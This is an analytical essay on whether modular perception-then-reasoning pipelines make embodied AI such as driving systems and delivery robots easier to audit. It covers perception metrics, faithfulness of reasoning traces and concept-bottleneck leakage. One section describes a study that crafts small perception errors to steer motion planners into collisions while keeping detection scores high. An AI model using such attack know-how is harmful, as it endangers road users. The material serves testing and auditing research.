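# Do Modular Perception-Then-Reasoning Pipelines Make Embodied AI Easier to Audit?

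## The two designs and what an audit needs from them

Embodied AI is AI that acts in the physical world through a body, such as a robot arm, a driverless car or a delivery robot. These systems must turn sensor data into movement, and engineers have two basic ways to build them. An end-to-end policy is one jointly trained neural network that maps sensor data to actions. A modular pipeline splits the work into stages with defined outputs: perception, then reasoning or planning, then control. The perception stage produces the intermediate evidence, which is an explicit record of the surroundings (such as a list of objects and their positions) that the later stages use.

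Engineers often defend modular pipelines by saying that people can check them. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) argue in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that interpretability is the design's main advantage because it lets engineers pinpoint a malfunctioning module. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, repeats the point from earlier literature without testing it. Tesla has abandoned the design, but its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, told a conference that the company used to work modularly "because it was so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

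### From camera image to action

Take a delivery robot that has reached a crossing and has to decide whether to roll into the road. In a classical pipeline, as Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, lay it out, sensors first collect raw data and a localisation layer works out where the machine is on a map. Perception then detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, planning produces a path, and control converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. For the robot at the crossing, perception boils the camera image down to one line:

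> pedestrian, 12 m, moving left, score 0.90; signal red

The reasoner is the stage that receives the evidence and selects an action. It could be a hand-written planner or a language model. Here it outputs "wait", and the control stage keeps the wheels still.

Real records are similar but longer. Autoware is an open-source driving system, and the Autoware Foundation documents each field in its object list: a probability that the object exists, a class with its own confidence level, position, motion, shape and predicted paths. This format separates the probability that something is there from the probability that it is a pedestrian, a distinction that the single score in the robot's line blurs. An older page, the Autoware Foundation's *Planning*, describes what the planner receives and returns. Besides the objects, it receives the state of a traffic light as one of eight values (red is number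 5, "unknown" is number 8). It returns a trajectory of up to 100 points, each with a position and a speed.

An end-to-end policy has no such line. The driving policy that Mirzaie and Rosenhahn study takes a front-camera image, the vehicle's speed and a navigation command, and returns brake and throttle values between 0 and 1 and a steering value between −1 and 1. It learns by imitating an expert driver, which is itself a program. Training runs the network on situations from the expert's record and adjusts the network's weights to shrink the gap between its output and the expert's. An encoder turns the image into arrays of numbers called feature maps. One branch of the network uses them to predict waypoints, another predicts control signals, and the system blends the two. The waypoints give people a readable intermediate output, a planned path, but it has no entry for a pedestrian or a red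 light. Those affect the brakes only through the feature maps.

Joint training appeals to its advocates because designers don't have to decide in advance which details, such as "moving left", need their own field. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that the error signal runs from the final action back to the raw input, so the network can in principle find whatever internal representation suits the whole driving task.

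A pipeline computes $e = P(s)$ and then $a = R(e)$, where $s$ is the sensor data, $e$ is the evidence and $a$ is the action. An end-to-end policy computes $a = \pi(s)$. The case for auditing through the record depends on $R$ receiving only $e$. Many real systems are hybrid architectures that compute $a = R(e, h)$, where $h$ represents learned numerical features that come from the same sensors and that no human can read.

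### Where real systems fall

Few current systems strictly follow either design. A survey of driving architectures, *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), finds that companies still mostly deploy modular systems, while researchers increasingly build designs in between. It sorts those designs by whether their parts communicate through explicit descriptions, latent features, or "query-based" interfaces, in which one part sends another an explicit request for implicit information.

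Autoware is close to the textbook pipeline. In the Autoware Foundation's *Autoware architecture v1*, perception feeds planning, planning feeds control, and control drives the vehicle. Sensing also feeds planning, so the object list is not the planner's only input. The current version moves further from the textbook pipeline. The Autoware Foundation's *Architecture design* describes AI planning alongside the older rule-based stack. Generators propose trajectories and a selector is meant to check them and pick one, but the selector does not run yet in release 2.0.0.

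Robots that plan with language models show a similar mix. *ESCA* (Huang, Keoliya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for household-style tasks in which perception produces a scene graph, a structured list of what each object is and how the objects relate, with a confidence score for every entry. The planner then receives both a text summary of the graph and images, which include the camera view and cutouts of the key objects.

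Waymo's driverless cars run a hybrid system that passes both learned features and explicit objects between its parts, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo also trains the system end to end. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI, points out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that a network trained this way can still have modules. Whether a system is called end-to-end matters less to an auditor than what passes between its parts and whether anyone can read it.

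Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are networks that build on a model of images and text and output robot or vehicle actions. Some first write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in plain language. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo does this, and *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes its steps. The model takes in images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a short text that links a driving decision to its causes. A second component, the "action expert", then refines random noise into acceleration and curvature values, which become the car's path.

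While it does so, the action expert draws on the model's full key-value cache, the internal numbers the model stores for everything it has processed, including images. *VLADriveBench* (2026) also describes an action component that attends to visual features along with the written reasoning. Camera input can therefore affect the steering without passing through the text, even though the text looks like intermediate evidence. NVIDIA nonetheless advertises its latest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, as helping developers "diagnose whether a failure originated in perception, reasoning, or action generation". This is also the selling point of modular pipelines, but the boundaries between those stages are much less firm in Alpamayo.

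Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, present a reasoning model that plans a task and leaves the movement to a separate VLA. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes the same division of labour. In the previous generation, the reasoning model sent the VLA an instruction for each step in ordinary language, which a person could read, and the VLA used its own vision to carry it out (Google DeepMind, 2025).

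Networks with no readable intermediate output are at the far end of the range. Nebot and Berrio Perez put Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12, from 2024, in this group, describing it as one network that runs from camera input to vehicle controls and replaces thousands of lines of hand-written code. It is hard to tell from outside whether such systems are fully end-to-end. Understanding AI suspects Tesla and the startup Wayve of playing down their modularity, and notes that Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" that the company has hardly explained. Sidewalk delivery robots are just as hard to classify. Coco Robotics' *Ultra Low Cost Purpose Built Autonomous Vehicles* lists precision mapping, end-to-end neural networks and human oversight together, so it is unclear whether a real robot at a crossing would log a pedestrian at all.

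### What an audit is for

In an audit, someone outside the team that builds or operates a system examines what the system did, why it did it, and whether claims about it are true. People want audits at three points.

Before deployment, an auditor checks how the system behaves, for example by running the delivery robot through many crossings and comparing each perception record with what was on the road. After a failure, an investigator wants an explanation. If the robot rolled out in front of someone and the log shows no pedestrian, the fault was probably in perception. If the log shows a pedestrian followed by "go", the fault was probably in reasoning. A regulator or insurer may also have to judge a developer's safety claims, such as that the robot never enters the road on red. These claims may be part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in its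 setting.

Most of the praise for pipelines doesn't directly concern any of this. Elluswamy spoke of debugging, and Nebot and Berrio Perez credit the modular design with simplifying it. But builders debug their own systems, with access to the source code and the ability to rerun anything. Understanding AI makes the stronger point that Waymo's engineers know what each module is for and can test it separately. If they know which objects are in a scene, they can check whether the perception module found them all. This is an advantage for people inside the company who already have the right answer to compare against, but an auditor may have neither inside access nor the right answer.

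### Readable and informative records

A person can understand a readable record. An informative record also gives that person true information about the scene or about why the machine acted. In *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) list mistaking readable records for informative ones among the recurring errors in research on language in robots: "Explicit language is not evidence of grounded content." They argue that a readable intermediate record is easier to inspect, but its readability does not show that the content matches the surroundings or that the robot relies on it when acting.

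The robot's line is readable, but it would be just as readable if the pedestrian were actually 6 metres away, or if the reasoner also had the camera image and stopped because of a parked van that the line never mentions.

A record can also be rich in information that nobody can read. Kapse notes that perception modules often output only a box and a class label, which drops context that a later decision could use. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI that no fixed list of variables is enough for good driving. A learned object representation like those Waymo researchers have published might capture how a pedestrian holds her head and legs, and so whether she is about to step off the kerb, which a label such as "moving left" leaves out. Making the record readable can therefore deprive the reasoner of useful information, which gives engineers a reason to add a second,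 unreadable channel.

### Five premises

The claim that pipelines are easier to audit rests on five premises.

1. **An auditor can check the evidence, and its important errors show.** If the pedestrian was really 6 metres away, a comparison of the line with the camera footage should reveal it. If perception missed a second pedestrian, the auditor has to notice a line that isn't there.

2. **The action depends on the evidence.** Dependence means that the evidence determines the action, with no other route from the sensors. Suppose someone changes the line to "no pedestrian; signal green" and leaves the camera image alone. The robot should now go. If it still waits, something outside the record is holding it.

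3. **The stated reasoning is faithful,** meaning that it is the process that produced the action. Say the robot logs "waiting because the signal is red" when only the pedestrian made it stop. The evidence is correct and the action depends on it, and the explanation is still false. At the next red signal with an empty crossing, the robot rolls into the road.

4. **An investigator can trace a failure to a stage.** This is error attribution. Huang and colleagues distinguish perception errors, such as objects that aren't there, from reasoning and planning errors, and add that early mistakes carry through into the plan. A robot that enters the road may have had a bad distance, a bad rule for using distances, or both.

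5. **Outsiders can obtain the records and use them.** The Autoware Foundation publishes its formats. Understanding AI's writer interviewed Dolgov and still had to infer from a 2024 research paper how Waymo's cars represent an object.

The premise about faithfulness has a more exact form in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which models a faithful policy as a chain

$$o \to z_1 \to z_2 \to \dots \to z_K \to a,$$

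from the observation $o$ through $K$ written reasoning steps to the action $a$, with each link depending only on the one before. For "mechanistic" faithfulness the written steps have to be causes of the action: overwrite "lane keeping" with "turn right", and the change must carry through to what the car does. "Behavioural" faithfulness is a weaker property that an observer can assess from the written traces alone. An auditor who has only a folder of logs can get no further than the weaker one. To establish the stronger one, someone has to intervene in the running model, so how much an outsider can learn about faithfulness turns on what access the developer grants.

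The premises can also fail separately, and different audits rely on different ones. A test of the perception stage before deployment can go ahead even if the reasoner's explanations are false. An account of why the robot rolled out requires dependence, because without it even a flawless record may have had nothing to do with the decision. Attribution gets harder as designs change. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* warns that safeguarding a system module by module reaches its limits once modules such as prediction and planning feed into each other.

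If all five premises hold, an auditor can learn a good deal from a pipeline, but that doesn't show that a pipeline is easier to audit than an end-to-end policy. An auditor with access to an end-to-end policy can keep its camera images and commands, paint the pedestrian out of an image, and run the policy again to see whether the robot still waits. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn train their driving network so that its feature maps pick out distinct regions of the image, which helps show what contributed to a command. Other designers have an end-to-end network produce readable side outputs. The comparison therefore has to give the auditor the same access to both designs. A pipeline with complete logs will be easier to audit than a policy with no logs, but mostly because of the logs.

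## Whether checking the recorded evidence reveals the errors that matter

To check a perception record, an auditor needs a reference to compare it with. In driving research, the reference is a set of human labels called the ground truth. People go through the sensor recordings and draw a box around every object, noting its class, position, heading and speed. Several of the studies below use nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes labelled this way. The auditor runs the perception stage on the same recordings and compares its output with the labels.

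### Scoring a record

The comparison begins by pairing objects. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, use a common rule: in each frame, an algorithm pairs predicted objects with labelled ones whose centres lie within 2 metres. A labelled object with no partner is a miss (a false negative, FN). A prediction with no partner is a phantom (a false positive, FP). With TP as the number of pairs,

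$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Precision is the share of predicted objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that perception detects. Position error is the average distance between predicted objects and the real objects matched to them, so it covers only matched objects. *DriveMamba* (2026), which presents a driving network, still reports the usual metrics: average precision, average errors in position, size, heading and velocity, and the nuScenes detection score, which combines these into one number.

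The delivery robot logged a pedestrian at 12 metres. If she was really at 11 metres, the scoring matches the two positions and records a 1-metre error. If she was at 6 metres, the match fails and the mistake counts twice, as a false detection at 12 metres and a missed pedestrian at 6. Scoring therefore reveals an error that large, provided somebody has labelled the scene. But the cut-off is crude. An object 2.1 metres out of place counts as a complete miss, though Kaul and colleagues point out that a real planner might still cope with it.

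### Equal scores, unequal danger

These scores give every object the same weight. Missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane costs as much recall as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Kaul and colleagues therefore rescored three detectors by the effort each error would cost the vehicle. For a phantom ahead, the braking it would trigger is

$$a = \frac{\Delta v^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t)},$$

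where $\Delta v$ is the closing speed, $R$ the distance and $t$ the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. A car approaching a stationary phantom at 8 m/s from 20 metres away would brake at about 1.8 m/s², which is gentle. But phantoms can last, so the metric multiplies the average braking by the phantom's duration. One phantom in their data persisted for 19 seconds and added up to 7.2 m/s of lost speed. For a missed object, they take the hardest braking that it would have demanded at any moment.

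A system that produces fewer phantom cars can still cause more needless braking. On nuScenes, the detector CenterPoint produced 40,172 phantom cars and its rival AB3DMOT produced 36,239. But AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer, so its needless braking totaled 60,242 m/s, against CenterPoint's 39,955 m/s. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, AB3DMOT had both fewer phantoms and less needless braking.

Kaul and colleagues set thresholds for critical errors, and between 65% and 93% of errors fell below them, so an auditor who reports a raw error count is mostly counting harmless errors. Kaul and colleagues' scores also overstate danger, because their method has no information about lanes. Around 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path. They recommend the method for finding failures that deserve a closer look, but advise against using it for safety certification.

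### Errors that change the plan

Kaul and colleagues estimate danger without running a planner, whereas Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, use the planner itself for measurement. They start from planners that assign a utility to each action in each possible state of the world and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Perception supplies the probabilities of those states.

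Let $p$ be the true distribution of states and $q$ the one that perception reports. Let $a^*$ be the best action given the truth, and $a$ some alternative. The planner's preference for $a^*$ over $a$ is the difference between their expected utilities, and a perception error shifts it by

$$\Delta \xi(a) = \langle \mu_q - \mu_p,\; U_{a^*} - U_a \rangle.$$

Here $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$ are the two distributions as vectors, $U_a$ is the utility of action $a$ across all states, and the angle brackets mean "multiply state by state and add up". Only the part of the error that lies along $U_{a^*} - U_a$ can change the result. Li and Yang call this part the planning-critical error. They call the rest, which is at right angles to $U_{a^*} - U_a$, the planning-invariant error, because it doesn't affect the comparison between the two actions, however large it is.

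The paper's example is a car 2 metres wide on a road 6 metres wide, with positions across the road measured from −3 to 3. A traffic cone stands between −3 and −2, but perception places it between −1 and 0, in the car's path. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the cone is in the path and 0 otherwise, while braking hard has a utility of −5 either way. The utility of driving on is 5 higher than that of braking for the cone's true position and 5 lower for its perceived position, so the car brakes unnecessarily and $\Delta\xi = -10$. The whole error has a squared length of 2. Its critical part has a squared length of $(-10)^2/150 = 2/3$, where 150 is the squared length of the utility difference. So one third of the error is planning-critical and two thirds is planning-invariant.

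Suppose perception had instead put the cone at the opposite edge, between 2 and 3. The position error would grow from 2 metres to 5, but $\Delta\xi$ would be zero and the car would rightly drive on. A position-error score would wrongly rank this mistake as worse than the first.

To score a real recording, Li and Yang proceed as follows:

1. Run the planner on the ground truth, and note its candidate actions and its choice, $a^*$.
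2. Run it on the perceived scene and add any new candidates to the pool.
3. For every candidate, sample world states from both versions of the scene and average the utilities to estimate $\Delta\xi$.
4. Take the lowest value as the score. Zero means that the error did no harm, and the cone example scores −10.

An earlier metric checks only whether the car's path changed, which is simpler but can misjudge how much an error matters. A large swerve around a phantom object may do little harm, while a slight swerve that still clips a real cone is serious. The metric also misses cases where a planner keeps the same path between two phantom cones but rates it as far riskier than before.

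The method gives some unexpected results. Li and Yang deleted a stationary vehicle from the record of a car travelling at 14 m/s that needed about 30 metres to stop. The omission counted as worse at 30 metres than at 20 under their score, because at 20 metres the car would have crashed even with perfect perception. Nearer omissions counted as worse under two of the three metrics they used for comparison, including the path-change metric. Their result is right for a single planning moment, but it shouldn't excuse the miss at 20 metres, since a vehicle missing from the record at 20 metres may also have been missing at 30.

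Human judgement gives the planning-based score some support. Li and Yang collected 258 pairs of scenes in which metrics differed on which perception error was worse, and asked ten drivers to decide. The drivers' choices matched the planning-based score rather than the nuScenes score 82% of the time, and rather than the path-change metric 61% of the time. During training, the nuScenes score of Li and Yang's own detector tended to rise through all 15 rounds, while the planning-based score hardly improved after the seventh.

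The drawback for an outside auditor is needing a working copy of the planner the vehicle uses, because scores from different planners aren't comparable. The auditor also has to score perception again after a major planner update. The method also requires utilities or a substitute for them. For one neural planner, Li and Yang used the probabilities it assigned to possible paths, but a language model that outputs only "wait" provides much less information.

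### High scores that end in a collision

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for records that score well on the common metrics but still lead the planner into a collision. They tested two planners in the CARLA driving simulator, one that plans by optimisation and one that follows a set path and adjusts its speed to the traffic. They first tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical detector errors in each scenario. They then deleted some detections from the object list and slightly shifted the positions and headings of others. Every record in this table led to a collision.

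| Planner | Scenario | Missed detections | Correct detections | Mean position error | nuScenes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-following | Following a vehicle in lane | 148 | 327 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
| Path-following | Following a vehicle that overtakes | 67 | 615 | 0.00 m | 0.94 |
| Optimising | Overtaking a stationary vehicle | 22 | 706 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Optimising | Right turn at a junction | 27 | 600 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
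| Optimising | Left turn across oncoming traffic | 1 | 389 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

In the left turn, one missed detection and position errors averaging 6 centimetres were enough. Most of the altered records scored above the 99th percentile of scores on real scenes for BEVFusion, a strong detector. A score can be this high because it averages over the whole drive, while the errors clustered when the car was close to another vehicle.

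These failures were constructed, and most of the collisions soon disappeared when Sadeghi and colleagues added small random changes to the altered records. Nobody can calculate how often such a combination would arise on a real road, but it can't be dismissed, because these errors were fairly likely under a statistical model of BEVFusion's mistakes. A detection score of 0.98 shows that perception is good on average, but not that the planner can avoid a collision when perception is wrong.

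The pipeline also has an advantage here. Sadeghi and colleagues could run the test because they could edit the object list between perception and planning. They excluded end-to-end systems, which have no such list.

### What the record leaves out

The robot's log line has fields for a class, a distance, a direction, a confidence score and a signal colour, but none for a police officer waving traffic through. If the robot should have acted on the officer's signal, every field can be correct and the line will still omit the important fact. Precision and recall won't reveal the omission if the ground-truth labels have the same fields. Li and Yang trained their detector on labels for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so a sofa lying in the road would appear in neither the detector's output nor the ground-truth labels.

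A more flexible vocabulary helps a little. *Pursuing Minimal Sufficiency in Spatial Reasoning* (Guo, Hou and colleagues, 2025) presents MSSR, a pipeline that answers questions about the layout of a scene from photographs. Its perception stage writes a short program that calls vision tools and stores their results as named entries. Its reasoning stage discards entries it doesn't need, requests any that are missing, and answers from what remains. These requests, which a planner given a fixed list cannot make, leave a trace of some omissions. In about 6% of the failures, the reasoner kept requesting information that perception could not supply, until the system reached its limit and forced an answer.

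MSSR also gives designers a reason to keep records short. In one test, cutting the average record from 17.3 entries to 5.9 raised accuracy from 45.8% to 48.3%. The gain is small, but it conflicts with the auditor's preference for a longer record.

Wrong numbers are harder to spot than wrong labels. In one of MSSR's failures, the perception stage drew the box for a window around the shower glass, a mistake anyone can see when the box is shown on the photograph. In another, a large mirror distorted the depth estimates, which made the coordinates wrong. Guo, Hou and colleagues describe numerical errors as "implicit and difficult to detect without external validation", and suggest adding a checking stage that draws the boxes and directions back onto the image. This would catch the shower glass error but help less with the mirror, because a box around the right object looks right even when its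 depth is wrong. An auditor would need a second measurement, such as a laser range reading. The same applies to the robot. From camera footage, a person could probably tell a pedestrian at 6 metres from one at 12, but might well accept 12 when the true distance was 9.

Missed objects, however, leave no entry to inspect. The system in *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the search for them by placing a hypothetical object at one location after another and checking whether the planner's action would change. It then re-examines at high resolution only the locations where the action would change and the detections that the current action depends on. On three driving datasets, it chose the same action as a full high-resolution scan on about 98% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels.

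Pham Cong and colleagues designed this to save computation while driving, but an auditor with the planner and the footage could use the same map to decide where to look for omissions. This approach would still miss two kinds of omission. The benchmark is a better detector's output, so an object that both detectors miss would go unnoticed. The hypothetical object must also be something the planner's input format can describe, which rules out the waving police officer.

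### Right answers from wrong perception

Evidence from models that answer questions about images suggests that an auditor who judges a robot's perception only by whether it acts correctly could miss perception errors. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) gave such models 150 picture puzzles from IQ tests and marked the written reasoning of the best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by hand. It solved 41% of the puzzles. The reasoning behind 29.0% of its correct answers contained a visual perception error, and only 54.8% of its correct answers were free of errors of any kind.

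These percentages rest on about 60 correct answers from a 2024 model, and puzzles are very different from traffic. They also depend on the model having used what it wrote about the picture to reach its answer. The pattern is still plausible. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of basic visual skills, notes that models can partly solve some benchmark questions from the wording alone. A robot can also be right by luck. If it misreads a green signal as red while a pedestrian is crossing, it correctly waits.

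Models have improved a lot since then, but most of their errors on easy questions are still errors of perception. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models in *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find simple, 316 of which include an image. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The two most common kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%), and either would make a robot's object list wrong.

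More reasoning did little to fix this. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered four versions of a question correctly on all four tries at each. Increasing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon raised this rate from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. This suggests that a stronger reasoner won't make up for a weak perception stage in a pipeline.

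When a model failed a question, its answer was a near miss 40% of the time, off by one or wrong in a single element. Such errors are hard to spot in a log, because a record of four pedestrians looks plausible even if there were five. Different models also tend to fail on the same images. In one group of four closely related spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. An auditor who checks a perception record by running a second model on the footage may therefore get the same wrong answer and take it as confirmation.

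The 73% is a share of wrong answers and doesn't measure how often perception fails on the road. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that earlier models had answered incorrectly, and they used a language model to classify the causes, though the share was similar, at 72%, when they used a second model. They also didn't check correct answers for hidden errors, so their study can't show whether the 29.0% has fallen.

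### What the record is still good for

Defenders of pipelines can reply that researchers know about these errors because there was a written record. Kanade and Ganu could identify faulty perception behind a correct answer because the model had described what it saw. Guo, Hou and colleagues manually reviewed half of MSSR's failures on one benchmark and attributed 55.9% to perception and 31.7% to reasoning. With an explicit record, an auditor can count perception errors even on days when nothing went wrong, which produce most of the data.

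Better metrics also make the error count more meaningful. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe missed detections from unsafe ones and adjusts average precision to cover only visible objects that significantly affect the vehicle's plan. If the score leaves it unclear whether a particular error matters, the auditor can run a simple repair test by correcting the entry and rerunning the planner to see whether the plan changes.

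The reply holds for an auditor who has labelled footage and a copy of the planner. Someone with only the log can do much less. They can look for contradictions, such as a pedestrian whose recorded distance jumps from 12 metres to 6 between consecutive frames, but they will miss a consistent error, such as a recorded distance that stays at 12 metres while she stands 6 metres away.

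## Whether the action depends on the recorded evidence

Even a correct perception record explains an action only if the action depends on it. With $o$ for the sensor data, $z$ for the evidence and $a$ for the action (the earlier formulas used $s$ and $e$ for the first two), dependence means that

$$a \perp o \mid z, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p(a \mid z, o) = p(a \mid z).$$

If the action depends only on the recorded evidence $z$, someone who knows $z$ cannot predict the action any better by also looking at the camera image. The reasoner may still choose partly at random, as language models often do, provided that $z$ alone determines the probability of each action.

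### The swap test and the edit test

In a swap test, the auditor holds $z$ fixed and varies $o$. The delivery robot's action should not change when its reasoner receives the same line as before, with the pedestrian and red signal, but the camera image now shows an empty street.

A robot that always waits would pass that test, so the auditor also needs an edit test, which holds $o$ fixed and varies $z$, as in the earlier change to "no pedestrian; signal green". The action has to change in the way the edit's meaning implies. If deleting the pedestrian entry made the robot reverse, the entry would affect the action, but the robot would not be using it as a report about a pedestrian.

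Logs can't replace these tests, because the image and the record change together in ordinary operation. A robot that acts entirely on the image could leave the same logs as one that acts on the record. The auditor therefore needs a running copy of the system, or a design in which the reasoner has no connection to the sensors. Such a design passes the swap test automatically, as long as $z$ includes every number the reasoner receives, which is usually much more than a person reading the log takes in.

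### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Researchers have studied this gap most closely in concept bottleneck models, which are pipelines in miniature. One network looks at a photograph of a bird and estimates concepts that people have named, such as "black wings" or "medium-sized". A second network picks the species from those estimates alone. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe the main ways to train them. Engineers can train the two networks separately, or train them jointly to minimise

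$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}},$$

where the first term penalises wrong concepts, the second penalises wrong final answers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

Joint training creates the problem because the first network can lower the task error by encoding any useful information in its estimates, which are numbers with many decimal places. Parisini and colleagues show this with two yes-or-no concepts and the task of deciding whether at least one is true. When they set $\lambda$ to 0.01, the estimate for the first concept was distributed more like the answer to the task than like the concept it was meant to represent. This is leakage, in which information reaches the reasoner through the evidence without being part of what the evidence means to a human reader.

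In their medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. Training can cause the existing concepts to encode signs of spread as well. A doctor who corrects the tumour grade may then also change this hidden information, shifting the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

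Suppose engineers trained the delivery robot's perception and reasoning stages jointly. In two equally likely scenes, the log records "pedestrian" with a confidence score. In one, the pedestrian is waiting for a bus, the score is 0.90, and the reasoning stage makes the robot go. In the other, she is about to step into the road, the score is 0.95, and the robot waits. Both actions may be sensible, but a person reading the log sees two near-certain detections of a pedestrian followed by opposite actions.

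Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure that fits this case. With $y$ as the outcome, $c$ as the true concept and $\hat c$ as the number passed on, leakage is

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains. Given only the label "pedestrian", the action is a coin toss, so $H(y \mid c) = -\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12 = 1$ bit. Given the score as well, the action is certain and the entropy is 0. One bit has passed that the label does not show, and it decides whether the robot enters the road.

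A reasoner that brakes harder for a more certain detection is using the score as a measure of confidence, which isn't leakage. The example involves leakage because the score represents the pedestrian's intentions, while its name suggests confidence.

This also complicates the edit test, because an auditor who changes "no pedestrian" to "pedestrian" must also choose a score to go with it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes the usual workaround. On the scale that many of these models use internally, "certainly true" corresponds to infinity, so practitioners insert the 95th percentile of the values the model normally produces. For the robot, that would be about 0.95, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the robot waits for every pedestrian.

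### Measuring leakage and blocking it

Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the outcome from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the model's concept estimates. They measure leakage as the second classifier's advantage over the first. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, their measurements mostly moved in the right direction, though a few were negative, which is impossible for real information. Parisini and colleagues instead compare how much information each concept estimate carries about the outcome, and about the other concepts, with how much the true label carries. Their scores were better than earlier measures at predicting how models respond to corrections.

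A cruder measure needs only accuracy figures. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{ACC}_{\text{model}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{true concepts}},\, 0),$$

the amount by which a model beats the best that anyone could do from the true concepts alone. On an image dataset with an incomplete set of concepts, an ordinary concept bottleneck model exceeded that ceiling. As the researchers replaced its estimates with the truth, it became less accurate, until it had fallen back to the ceiling. An auditor can look for the same symptom: if correcting a record makes decisions worse, the errors may have been carrying useful information. All these measures need many labelled cases, so none of them can establish whether leakage affected one particular crash.

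The simplest remedy is to round each estimate to 0 or 1 before passing it on, which produces "hard concepts." Both of the robot's scores then become 1, and the extra bit disappears. Parisini and colleagues hold that this makes leakage impossible if engineers also train the concept network separately from the task. Makonnen and colleagues cite experiments in which hard concepts still leaked, though less. Both can be right, because joint training could still teach the network to use a yes-or-no entry as a signal, for instance by switching on "carrying umbrella" whenever someone is about to cross.

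Hard concepts reduce accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that models using hard concepts start with far lower accuracy than its own models, whose training penalises surplus information. The models using hard concepts also improve much more slowly when a user corrects only a few concepts.

Almudévar and colleagues likewise keep the continuous numbers but penalise $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information that the $j$-th number carries about the input beyond its own concept. When the penalty reaches zero, the number follows the same distribution in every scene with the same label. The robot's scores would no longer distinguish the woman at the bus stop from the woman stepping into the road, so the robot would have to treat them alike unless its designers added a field for "about to cross".

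### The case for letting some information through

Designers can't add a field for everything, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that they should stop trying to eliminate leakage. In one experiment on a bird dataset with only 22 concepts, a model restricted to those concepts identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid that also passed along 500 unlabelled numbers reached 73.3% and estimated the named concepts about as well.

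Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $X$ the input and $C$ the true concepts. Each concept's representation $\hat C_i$ splits into $\bar C_i$, the part that a correction overwrites, and a remainder $R_i$, with $R$ for all the remainders together. The conditions are

$$\underbrace{I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)}_{\text{sufficiency}}, \qquad \underbrace{I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i})}_{\text{localisation}},$$

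where $-i$ means all concepts except the $i$-th. Sufficiency means that the remainder holds everything relevant that the named concepts lack. Localisation means that what matters about a concept sits in the part that a correction changes. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss for errors that remain after setting every concept to its true value. The resulting hybrid relied on familiar concepts: for each species, its five largest weights shared 4.31 entries on average with those of the restricted model. Two training runs of the restricted model shared 4.45.

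This is a good argument for a user who wants an accurate model that responds to corrections, but it is weaker for an auditor. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a leak-free model can't fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete, but that confuses the model's accuracy with whether the record explains its answers. The restricted model is wrong more often, yet it computes every answer from the 22 listed estimates, so the record contains the whole cause of each mistake. The hybrid's gain of almost 26 points probably comes from the 500 numbers that nobody can read.

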